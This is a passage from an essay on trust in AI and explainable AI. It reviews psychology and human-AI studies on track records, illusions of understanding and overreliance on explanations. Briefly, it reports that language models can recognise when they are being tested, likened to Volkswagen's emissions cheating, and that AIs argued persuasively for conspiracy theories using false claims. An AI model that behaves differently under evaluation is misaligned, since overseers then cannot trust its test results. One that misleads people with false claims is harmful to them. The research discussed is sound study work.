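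The sociologist Niklas Luhmann, whom Ryan cites, saw trust as a way of planning for the future as if it were certain while knowing that it is not. Lee and See describe trust in automation similarly: people rely on it when they cannot supervise everything, and it guides them in situations that no procedure covers. Anyone who understood a machine well enough to predict its every output would not need to trust it, so requiring that much understanding first would allow trust only when it was no longer useful.

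Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) argue in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* that explanation can fail even between honest and motivated parties who communicate perfectly. They model an explainer's knowledge as a network of *N* concepts, of which the listener shares *K*. To explain something new, the explainer has to find a shared concept and connect the new one to it. If the explainer tries concepts one at a time without knowing which are shared, the expected number of attempts is *N*/(*K* + 1). With 300 concepts, that is 10 attempts if 29 are shared and 100 if only two are.

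Each attempt to explain also takes time, and each failure is evidence that there is little common ground. If every possible amount of overlap seems equally likely at the start, the chance of success is one half on the first attempt, about a third on the second if the first fails, and about a quarter on the third if both fail. If the time spent on an attempt is worth 30% of the value of success, giving up after two failures makes sense, even though an explanation that would work may exist. In one of Truong and colleagues' examples, an engineer has to explain a random forest to a doctor during a consultation. Comparing the trees to second opinions would work, but the engineer may not think of it in time. An expert or AI that knows more has more concepts to search through, so the most knowledgeable systems may be the hardest to explain.

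The model shows that explanation can fail, but not how often. It also treats explaining as all or nothing, when a doctor might need only one fact, such as that the forest's training data included no patients under 18. Truong and colleagues regard trust as an inferior substitute, since people who accept a conclusion on trust cannot easily adapt it or pass it on. They still advise developers to build verifiable track records in particular fields, because people trust calculators for their history of correct sums.

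The best-known argument that a good track record is enough to justify trust comes from medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and still do not know exactly why lithium steadies people's moods. They had evidence that both drugs worked. He thought it would be a mistake to hold AI to a higher standard, especially if that meant choosing a less accurate model because it was easier to explain.

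*Grounds for Trust* (2018), by Juan Manuel Durán and Nico Formanek, gives a philosophical basis for trusting computer simulations that are too complex for anyone to follow. In the theory of knowledge, reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't say how the process works. Durán and Formanek's *computational reliabilism* applies this to computers and lists the kinds of evidence that can show a computation to be reliable: checks of the software and of its results against the world, tests of whether the results hold up when assumptions change, the history of similar methods, and expert judgment. Assembling this evidence takes a good deal of knowledge, but it doesn't require following the computation step by step.

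Shen makes the most sweeping version of the argument, which distinguishes four levels of access to a model. At level 0, people do not know that the model exists. At level 1, they know about it but can run it only to a limited extent. At level 2, they can run it as often as they like on any data, but cannot see inside it. At level 3, they can also see how it works. Shen defines trust in a model as a judgment of how likely it is to behave as required, and argues that level 2 is enough for this because people can test any behaviour they care about. Pacemaker patients do something like this when they check their own pulse at first and gradually stop as the device proves reliable.

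Shen also argues that level 3 knowledge without testing is not enough for most real problems. Programmers can trust a short program after reading it, but they test long ones. The computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned users of some code that he had "only proved it correct, not tried it". Drug regulators ask for trials even when the theory behind a drug is convincing.

This last part of the argument is convincing. The claim about level 2 is more open to question, because Shen derives it from definitions. Being able to run a model on any data greatly helps someone who has the right data and knows the right answers. Shen concedes that the work can be enormous. A loan officer who sees one score per applicant is at level 1 anyway.

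### What a test record cannot settle

A test record is evidence about conditions like those of the tests. Even under those conditions, a perfect score on 300 random tests does not rule out a failure rate of 1%, because a system that fails that often still has about a 5% chance of passing them all. More tests would reduce that uncertainty, but not the uncertainty about kinds of cases that the testers left out.

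It can also be unclear which test results apply to a particular case. Suppose a credit model was right about 92% of 10,000 past applicants, 84% of the 900 who were self-employed, and six of the nine who ran restaurants. A restaurant owner now applies for a loan. The figure for restaurant owners, 67%, is the most specific, but it is based on only nine people, and the 92% is based mostly on people unlike her. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. Statisticians have sensible ways to combine such figures, but these also depend on assumptions about which differences between applicants matter. Some knowledge of the model could help the loan officer. If the model relies on bank balances and hardly uses employment status, the officer should ask how restaurant owners' balances differ from other people's.

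Shen recommends stating the contract precisely and testing on data that fit it. That is good advice where people can follow it, but Shen accepts that they sometimes cannot, and that interpretability then has an advantage. A person who sees how a model works may realise that it is unfair before they can say which definition of fairness it violates.

A system that can recognise a test is the hardest case for behavioural testing. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Shen stresses that an AI model is a fixed function, which always gives the same output for the same input. Volkswagen's software was too, but laboratory tests still did not reveal the cars' emissions on the road, because the software received different inputs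 there.

Researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust fumes during ordinary driving, which is still a test of behaviour. A defender of track records can therefore reply that the regulators used the wrong tests. This reply works less well for language models, which can pick up on cues that the testers never noticed. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), found that leading models could often distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, though people did better. A model that can recognise tests does not necessarily behave differently in them, but its good test results are weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use, and repeating the same sort of test does not fix that.

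### A drug and a hospital classifier

Lithium seems to show that a good track record can justify trust without understanding. Randomised trials can show that a drug caused patients' improvement even if nobody knows how. Pharmacies sell the same substance that the trials tested, and it doesn't act differently because it is being tested. These are large advantages over an AI model that its vendor may update next month.

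Doctors do know that the kidneys remove lithium from the body and that the dose that helps is not far below the dose that poisons. So they monitor patients' blood, and they worry when someone taking lithium becomes dehydrated, develops kidney disease or starts certain blood pressure drugs. A trial on people with healthy kidneys would not have shown that the same dose could harm these patients. Doctors can prescribe lithium safely without knowing why it works, but only because they know something about when it stops being safe.

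A classifier's track record can mislead when the software is used somewhere new. According to Shen, a common error with early medical models was to train one on patients from one hospital, find that it did well there, and conclude that it would do well at another.

How much a doctor should trust a classifier depends partly on the patients it is used on. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of chest X-rays from patients with pneumonia and wrongly flags 10% of the others. At hospital A, 300 of every 1,000 patients X-rayed have pneumonia. The classifier flags 270 of them and 70 others, so 79% of its flags are correct. At hospital B, only 20 in 1,000 have pneumonia. The classifier flags 18 of them and 98 others, so only 16% of its flags are correct. Its overall accuracy is 90% at both hospitals. A doctor at hospital B who understood every detail of the algorithm but didn't know that pneumonia was rarer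 there would trust its flags far too much.

The classifier may also have learned a pattern that holds only at hospital A. If the sickest patients there are X-rayed in bed with a portable machine, a model can score well by recognising images from that machine. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several American hospital systems, and in three of five comparisons the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals. The networks could also identify which hospital system an X-ray came from with very high accuracy, which gave them a possible shortcut.

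Someone who favours track records would test the classifier at hospital B before using it there. Hospital B should do that whatever it knows about the model, but the test takes time and correctly labelled X-rays, and the hospital may need to repeat it when it buys new scanners. Someone who looked inside the model and found that it relied on signs of the portable machine could have warned hospital B without any new X-rays.

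Shen agrees that interpretability is especially good for this kind of warning. In one case, an image classifier identified chocolate sauce partly by the presence of spoons, so it will do badly on sauce without a spoon. Inspection gives much weaker grounds for concluding that a model will do well. Even if an inspection shows that the pneumonia model attends to the lungs, the model may have other faults, and hospital B still does not know how often it will be right.

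### The understanding that people still need

In both cases, people needed some knowledge of what the thing's success depended on and whether those conditions still held, but they did not need to know why it worked. For hospital B, this means knowing which patients and scanners the tests covered, how common pneumonia was among those patients, and how its own patients differ. None of this requires following the model's calculations.

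Philosophers who accept unexplainable AI may not be far from this position. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, holds that people can appropriately trust such systems if they have a sound inductive basis, meaning good grounds for expecting future cases to turn out like past ones. Ning Fan replied that the systems' opacity rules this out, and Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. The hospital example suggests that much depends on what counts as sound. Nobody can judge whether hospital A's results are a sound basis for decisions at hospital B without some idea of what could make the two differ.

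Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, define a system as trustworthy to a particular person if it works properly in the context and that person would be justified in believing so. A new cancer detector can therefore be trustworthy to the engineer who built it but not to an oncologist who knows nothing about it. Kästner and colleagues think explanations can supply the missing justification. Under their definition, good test results could also supply it, if the oncologist knew how far they applied to her patients.

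How much people need to know about how a system works internally depends on how well they can test it. They need to know very little about a model that sorts the same kind of X-ray every day while a radiologist confirms each result. They need to know more when the cases are new, when the correct answer arrives late or never, or when a failure would do too much harm for them to learn by trial and error. The need is greatest for a system that may be able to detect when it is being tested, because it may behave differently in use. Users need not have this knowledge themselves and can often rely on experts or auditors instead.

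A modest version of premise 2 is therefore right. Understanding a system helps people sort its good outputs from its bad ones when it shows them where the system's track record stops applying. An explanation that marks the important areas of one X-ray might draw the radiologist's attention to the portable machine's label in the corner, but she would not learn from it that every patient in the tests came from another hospital.

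## Why people accept explanations that do not inform them

Premise 3, that explanations help people understand the system, is false if explanations only make people feel that they understand it. A loan officer may be sure she knows why the model refused an applicant and still be unable to predict its next decision. Psychologists have found many situations in which people feel that they understand something when they don't.

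### Felt understanding

Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argued that scientists and laypeople alike treat felt understanding, the sense of having understood something, as a sign of a good explanation, although a good explanation can lack it and a bad one can produce it. The philosopher Charles Peirce had compared the moment of accepting an explanation to a key turning in a lock. Trout replied that alchemists surely had the same feeling, as did the ancient physician Galen when he attributed a patient's melancholy to black bile.

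Trout traces the feeling of understanding partly to overconfidence and hindsight bias. Overconfidence is being surer of one's judgments than their accuracy warrants. Hindsight bias makes an outcome look predictable once people know it. A loan officer who learns that the model refused an applicant, and then that the loan was for 48 months, may think she would have predicted the refusal. She can test this only by guessing the next decision before she sees it. The feeling can also discourage people from testing themselves, because Trout says it can be so comforting that they stop looking for a better explanation.

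Trout admits that the feeling sometimes accompanies true explanations. Darwin, for example, found natural selection very satisfactory. De Regt (2004) replied in *Discussion note*, defending a pragmatic idea of understanding that does matter for knowledge. They disagree about whether understanding belongs in a theory of scientific explanation. For premise 3, the important question is how well the feeling matches the ability.

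### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found a way to measure the mismatch between how well people think they understand something and how well they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a zip or a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and other researchers later calculated from two of the original studies that the drop was about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect.

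People overestimate how well they understand mechanisms, which Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as capital cities, so it isn't just general overconfidence. People can picture a zip and name its parts, and they mistake this for knowing how the parts work together. It is also unclear what a full explanation of a zip would include, whereas people know at once whether they can name the capital of Peru. Few people often practise explaining mechanisms. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, everyday language adds to the confusion. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, and may come away thinking they know how the speaker works.

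In three experiments, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, reproduced the drop in people's ratings of their own understanding after they try to explain something. The usual account is that explaining exposes gaps in their knowledge. But people who tried to explain how a zip works also rated their understanding of how snow forms lower, though nobody had asked them to explain it. If explaining only exposed gaps in their knowledge of zips, their ratings for snow should not have changed. Trying to explain one thing may make people feel more ignorant in general. A drop in ratings is therefore poor evidence of what exactly someone has failed to understand, and it is better to test their predictions as well.

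Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, did both with explanations of an AI model. Their participants played private lenders on a fictional lending website, where a random forest predicted each applicant's risk of default. The screen showed a table of 16 applicants, with each detail shaded red if it raised the predicted risk and blue if it lowered it. The SHAP score determined the strength of the colour. For example, having three or more dependents lowered one applicant's predicted risk by seven percentage points from a starting value of 32%. Participants could load more applicants, or invent one and see what the model predicted.

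In the larger of two studies, 107 people took part online. After five minutes with the predictions alone, they rated their understanding of the model at 4.33 out of 7 on average. With the explanations, this rose to 4.75. It hardly changed when they had to describe how the model worked (4.61) or predict its output for new applicants (4.63). They answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, when guessing would have produced 1.86. After they saw their results, their average rating fell to 3.64, which was lower than before they had seen any explanations.

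Another 40 people took part with a moderator present. They spent more than twice as long exploring the explanations but did only slightly better on the test, with 2.85 correct answers on average. Describing the model did lower their ratings, from 4.60 to 3.95. People who put more effort into an explanation may notice more of what they can't explain.

The online participants didn't notice during the test how badly they were doing. This is more telling than the final drop, because anyone who learns that they have failed most of a test will probably lower their opinion of themselves. The experiment cannot show how much the explanations taught them, because everyone who took the test had seen explanations. But a researcher who had asked them only how well they understood the model, as many researchers do, would have concluded that the explanations were a success.

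### Empty reasons and irrelevant detail

In 1978 Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz published an experiment in which someone asked people at a photocopier to let them go first. When the person had five pages to copy and gave no reason, 60% agreed. That rose to 94% when the person claimed to be in a rush, and to 93% when the person said "because I have to make copies", which added no information. Langer thought people were responding to the form of the request without thinking about its content.

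This worked only for small favours. When the person had 20 pages, the empty reason did no better than no reason (24% agreed in both cases), while saying they were in a rush raised agreement to 42%. Valerie Folkes partly repeated the experiment in 1985 and found that people distinguish between reasons even for small favours. They were less willing to help when the reason was something the person asking could control, such as not wanting to wait.

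A lender that uses AI would be giving an empty reason if it told an applicant, "We refused your loan because our model assessed your application as high-risk." In 2019 Malin Eiband and her colleagues tested empty explanations with a prototype app that recommended food. One group got recommendations without explanations, another got explanations that contained no information, and a third got real ones. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones, but the study had only 30 participants, so it could easily have missed a difference. In *Human-centric Explanation Facilities*, Chromik (2021) warns that companies could use such explanations to deceive their customers.

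Real explanations can have a similar effect. In *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), a system answered questions about pictures and explained its answers in ordinary sentences. For some participants, the researchers gave the system the pictures without colour. The researchers expected the explanations to help people notice that the system could not see colours, but the explanations did not help. They generally made the system seem more competent, whether or not it had received the colours.

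Technical detail can also make a bad explanation more satisfying. Deena Skolnick Weisberg and colleagues (2008) gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with either a good explanation or a bad one that only restated the finding. Some versions also included an irrelevant remark about brain scans. Laypeople and students on a neuroscience course found the bad explanations more satisfying with the remark than without it, but neuroscience experts did not. Later researchers found the same effect with written remarks, though adding pictures of brains made little difference.

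In 2016 Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor showed that the effect extends beyond neuroscience to other sciences. People preferred explanations that included irrelevant information from a more fundamental science, such as chemistry in an explanation of something biological. They may expect a description of smaller parts to be a deeper explanation. If so, readers could find an account of a language model's internal layers convincing for the same reason.

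Some evidence suggests that technical detail does not always impress people. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) reports an experiment with four kinds of AI explanation, one of which described the model's architecture. Participants found this description hard to understand, yet not detailed enough. Irrelevant detail may impress people only if they can follow it, as they can with a plain sentence about brain scans.

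### Simple causes and confident explainers

Tania Lombrozo (2007) tested how much people value simplicity by asking them to diagnose aliens. An alien has two symptoms, which could come from one disease that causes both or from two diseases that cause one each. If the single disease affects one alien in 10,000 and each of the other two independently affects one in 50, then one alien in 2,500 has both, so two diseases are four times as likely as one. Lombrozo found that people wanted disproportionately strong evidence before they preferred the two diseases. Those who chose the simpler but less likely explanation also tended to overestimate how common the single disease was. When two diseases were clearly more likely, however, people could overcome their preference for simplicity.

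The preference may also be weaker outside the laboratory. Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues (2017) had people rate real answers to everyday questions from Reddit. The raters tended to prefer answers that mentioned more causes.

Simplicity matters in explanations of AI because they usually become simpler by leaving something out. In the same experiment with four kinds of explanation, participants found lists of important features and pictures of the boundary between the model's answers easiest to understand. With these explanations, they did well on questions about the information they had received but badly on questions about what had not been specified, so how easy an explanation seemed gave them little indication of how much it covered.

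People also persuade themselves by explaining. In 1980 Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross gave people two case histories suggesting that risk-takers make good firefighters, or two suggesting that they make bad ones. Some participants wrote down why this might be so. The researchers then revealed that the cases were invented, but participants went on believing in the connection, especially if they had explained it. In a review of such experiments, Derek Koehler (1991) proposed that people who explain a claim temporarily treat it as true, which affects what evidence they notice and how they interpret it, and that these effects outlast the exercise. Explaining why the opposite might be true can reduce their confidence in the claim.

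This result is compatible with Rozenblit and Keil's finding that participants became less confident after explaining, because the two experiments measured confidence in different things. A loan officer may become less sure that she understands the random forest after describing how it works, but more sure that a particular applicant is a bad risk after saying why he is. Asking bank staff to write a reason beside every AI recommendation they accept might therefore make them more confident in the recommendations without helping them spot mistakes.

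### What people expect of an explanation

Some of these mistakes come from habits that work well in conversation. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveyed more than 250 publications, mainly in philosophy and psychology, to describe how people explain things to each other. Miller's main complaint was that AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, even though they were the people least able to judge what a layperson would find useful.

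Everyday explanations are *contrastive*. Someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else. The letter to the German loan applicant gave this kind of explanation by comparing the length of the loan with the average among approved applicants, so it could leave out everything the applicant had in common with them. But the explanation depends on the comparison. If the applicant were compared with a successful one who had asked for an equally long loan, the length would explain nothing, and the main difference might be the checking account. A reader who sees only one comparison can mistake its result for the model's general rule.

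Explanations are also *selected*. People rarely want every cause of an event, so they pick one or two, and biases affect their choice. No loan officer could use a complete account of how a hundred decision trees voted, so an explanation has to leave most of it out. Readers may not notice the omissions, or may fill them in for themselves. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reviews studies in which people generalized from an explanation of one decision to the whole model, or read more into highlighted parts of an image than the highlighting supported.

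Miller calls explanations *social*, meaning that they are part of an interaction in which people adapt what they say to what they think the other person believes. A colleague who explains a refusal to the loan officer will skip what the officer already knows and mention what is unusual. The officer can reasonably assume that what the colleague mentions is important and that nothing important is missing. If she assumes the same about a list of the three largest SHAP scores, she may be wrong on both points, because the program that produced the list did not consider what she knew.

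Miller also found that people are more satisfied with causes than with statistics. This preference is a particular problem with credit models, which learn from correlations. A loan officer who reads that a long loan term increased an applicant's risk score may conclude that long loans cause people to default. But perhaps people who are short of money ask for longer loans. In that case, persuading the applicant to accept a shorter term would lower the score but make the repayments harder to afford.

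### Experts and their tools

In some respects, experts are better than novices at recognizing explanations that do not inform them. The neuroscientists in Weisberg's study were not misled by irrelevant neuroscience. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments with users, cites a study in which AI novices gained less from explanations than experts did and were more likely to be satisfied without good reason.

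But expertise can also create an illusion of understanding. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study of graduates who overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own degree subjects, such as the laws of thermodynamics, but not everyday topics such as how Wi-Fi works. Presumably they had once understood what they had studied and had not noticed how much they had forgotten. The philosopher Petri Ylikoski argues in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) that working scientists may have this illusion too.

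Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied experts using interpretability tools for their intended purpose, in an experiment described in MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020). Eleven AI professionals at Microsoft examined a model trained on income data from the 1994 US census, using two popular tools that chart what a model has picked up on. The tools sometimes helped them spot missing data. More often, the participants misread the charts or trusted them too much, and some could not describe what the charts showed. They became more willing to deploy the model even when they felt that something was wrong with it, and even when the researchers had manipulated the output so that the explanations made no sense.

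A follow-up survey of around 200 machine-learning professionals found similar confusion. Many were willing to use the charts to decide whether to use a model, while admitting that they didn't understand the mathematics behind them. Kaur was surprised that people invented stories to justify oddities in the data. Koehler's review suggests this is dangerous because someone who has explained an oddity is likely to believe the explanation. Kaur blamed automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgment. People were favouring the output of tools meant to help them question a machine.

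The experiment shows that technical training is not enough to prevent such mistakes. However, the sample was small, with eleven people from one company, and the experiment did not measure how often data scientists make these mistakes at work, where they have colleagues and more time.

### The loss of "I don't know"

People who feel that they understand something have no reason to say "I don't know". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Everyone could decline to answer, and some could also consult an AI. The researchers had chosen questions that this AI nearly always got wrong.

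In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with it declined 6%. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. The third experiment also measured confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it. Across the experiments with no money at stake, people without the AI answered 27.5% of questions correctly, and people with it answered 9.2% correctly. The AI must therefore have led people to give wrong answers to some questions they would otherwise have answered correctly, as well as to some they would have declined to answer.

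In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing. These incentives made people rely on the AI less. In the third experiment, for example, they consulted it on 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44, and their share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17%. But they answered "I don't know" to only 2% of the questions, compared with 21% for people who had the same incentives and no AI. At these rates, the average participant would have lost about 38 cents with the AI and about 8 cents without it.

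With those payments, it makes sense to answer a question whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. The people with the AI had an average confidence of 73.5, so most of their decisions to answer probably made sense given what they believed. Their mistake was being too confident. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically and the results were much the same, so the effect does not depend on people choosing to ask for it.

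Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately used a weak AI, and leading models correctly answered most of the questions they tried. Nobody has tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually correct, and doing so may be sensible with such an AI. The participants had no way of knowing that this AI was likely to get these questions wrong. The AI also gave brief answers with no real explanations, so the experiments show that brief answers alone can make people feel that they know enough, but not what explanations would have added.

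### Are people really so easy to satisfy?

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber take a more favorable view of human judgment. They and other researchers use the term *epistemic vigilance* for the ways people protect themselves from false information, such as checking whether a speaker is competent and honest and whether a claim fits what they already know. In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Mercier and Sperber argue that people are lazy about their own arguments but much more demanding about other people's, especially when they disagree with the conclusion.

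Others defend the habits as shortcuts that usually work. Lombrozo has argued that looking for simple, general explanations helps people learn. In one of her experiments with Joseph Jay Williams, people who explained why items belonged to a category were more likely to discover the subtle rule behind it than people who described the items carefully. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, accepts that laypeople's understanding is coarse and full of gaps, and that they overrate it, but points out that scientists may not be so different and that science still works. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, adds that every explanation is incomplete, so an incomplete one is not necessarily an illusion.

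People also may not need the details. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) gives the example of a car's warning light. An irregular fuel flow may have triggered the light, but the driver only needs to know that a mechanic should look at the car.

People are often right to accept a reason without examining it. Letting a stranger copy five pages takes a minute, so there is little point in examining the stranger's reason for asking. Such shortcuts are more dangerous when people can't check a claim against what they know and don't know how reliable its source is. Many people are in that position when they read an explanation of an AI's output.

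Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested vigilance directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI instructed to argue either for or against it. The great majority of the theories were false, so if people can tell good arguments from bad ones, the AI should have been more persuasive when it argued against them.

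In the first experiment, belief in the theory, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the AI argued against it. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant. About a quarter of the AI's claims in favour of the theories were false, yet participants rated its arguments for the theories as stronger than its arguments against them and felt they had learned more new information from the arguments in favour. In another experiment with four leading models of the time, three persuaded people in both directions, while GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for the theories.

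Some results do support vigilance. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. When a second conversation corrected the AI's false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. They were also more careful about what they would tell others. Hearing the case against a theory made them much less willing to share social media posts supporting it, while hearing the case for it had little effect on sharing. People who often used AI were harder to persuade in either direction. Vigilance seems to work better when people have a second source, or a reputation to protect, than while they are talking with a fluent AI.

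Telling the AI to use only accurate arguments made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting the theories, partly because it sometimes argued against them instead. But belief in the theories still rose by 4.6 points on average. Costello and colleagues found that the AI could mislead people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Similarly, a loan officer could check every figure in the letter to the German applicant, find them all correct, and still not know what the letter left out about the model.

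## What explanations do to people's decisions

An explanation might make people follow an AI more often without making them any better at noticing its mistakes. Psychologists saw something like this well before explainable AI became a large field. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) describes three studies in which students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with the help of an automated aid. The students first assumed that the aid was reliable, but after watching it make mistakes they distrusted it, even when it was reliable. Students who learned why the aid might err, for instance because a tree's shadow can look like a person, trusted it more and relied on it more, even when this wasn't warranted.

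A careful student could have used this explanation to double-check the shadows, but students seem to have treated it more as an excuse for the aid's mistakes. Perhaps a mistake is less alarming when its cause is known. Forgiving the mistakes was sensible if the aid was good, because the alternative was disuse, but it meant overreliance if the aid was bad.

To find out whether an explanation does more than this, researchers have to compare people who see only an AI's answers with people who see the same answers and an explanation. They also have to include cases where the AI is wrong. Many experiments lack either the comparison or these cases.

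### Apartments, beer reviews and chest X-rays

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. In the first, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. Most of them had help from a linear regression, a model that multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and adds up the results. For each apartment, these participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Some could see the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Its predictions were the same in every group, so any difference between these groups had to come from how the researchers presented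 the model.

A model's full formula is about as complete and truthful as an explanation can be. People who saw a two-feature formula for apartment prices were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it in at least one useful sense. But they did not follow its predictions significantly more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its formula, even though the model was more accurate than they were. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who could see a formula corrected these prices less than people who could not.

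The participants gained some understanding of the model, but that understanding did not help them decide when to rely on it. This is a problem for premise 2 as well as premise 3.

The other experiments suggest that the formula took up too much of people's attention. The second used prices closer to the American median and had much the same results. In the third, participants estimated each price before they saw the model, and those who then saw a formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, the formula did almost no harm to participants who saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual. Such a note is possible only if a person or software can recognise unusual cases in advance.

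By 2021, several other studies had reported that explanations helped people make better decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy alone and 75% with an AI that explained its answers, but the AI alone scored 87%. In the apartment experiments, the average error was $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with the model and $200,000 for the model alone. When the AI is that much better than people, anything that makes them defer to it will improve their accuracy.

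Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. In two, participants decided whether a review was positive or negative, with one task using beer reviews and the other book reviews. The third used logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right. For the reviews, participants earned a bonus if they scored above 90%, which they could not do by always agreeing with the AI. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Other groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted passages in the reviews and short arguments written by a person for the logic questions.

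On all three tasks, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not improve their results further. On the beer reviews, people scored 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the words that had most influenced the answer. Although the averages don't show it, explaining the AI's answer on the beer reviews and the logic questions raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

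Bansal and colleagues also tested explanations that added the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI had low confidence in its answer. People then agreed with the AI's low-confidence answers less often, but their scores did not improve significantly. On the logic questions, however, 63% of the people who saw these explanations said the AI's assistance had helped them, compared with 45% of those who saw only its answer and confidence.

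For book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% on the reviews the AI got wrong. Most people working alone judged those reviews correctly, so participants may have noticed some obvious mistakes and become more wary of the AI.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely it was that each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when the clinicians also saw heat maps of the areas on the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

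The researchers also built some deliberately biased models, including one that gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Predictions from the biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. When the researchers added heat maps, which highlighted areas with no bearing on the diagnosis, the loss was 9.1 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So these explanations did not increase overreliance, as Bansal's did on two of the three tasks. But they did very little to expose models that were using the wrong evidence, even though showing the evidence should make that fault visible.

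Explanations have not clearly improved specialists' decisions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) rates only eight of the studies it reviews as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, according to the review, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant, and it could partly reflect practice, because everyone went through the three conditions in the same order.

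### Pooled results

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into an average. Recent meta-analyses on AI advice are easy to misread because they make different comparisons. Two of them report their results in standard deviations, which measure how widely participants' scores vary.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured human-AI synergy, which is how much better a person and an AI do together than the better of the two does alone. The combinations tended to do better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two, with a synergy of −0.23 standard deviations. Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference to synergy.

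Explanations may still be useful despite this result, because synergy is a demanding standard. In the study of fake hotel reviews, the AI and its explanations raised people's accuracy by more than 23 percentage points, but synergy was still about −12 points because the AI alone was so accurate. The experiments also differed in many ways besides whether they included explanations, such as whether participants received outcome feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the same studies, links explanations to positive synergy only where participants received that feedback.

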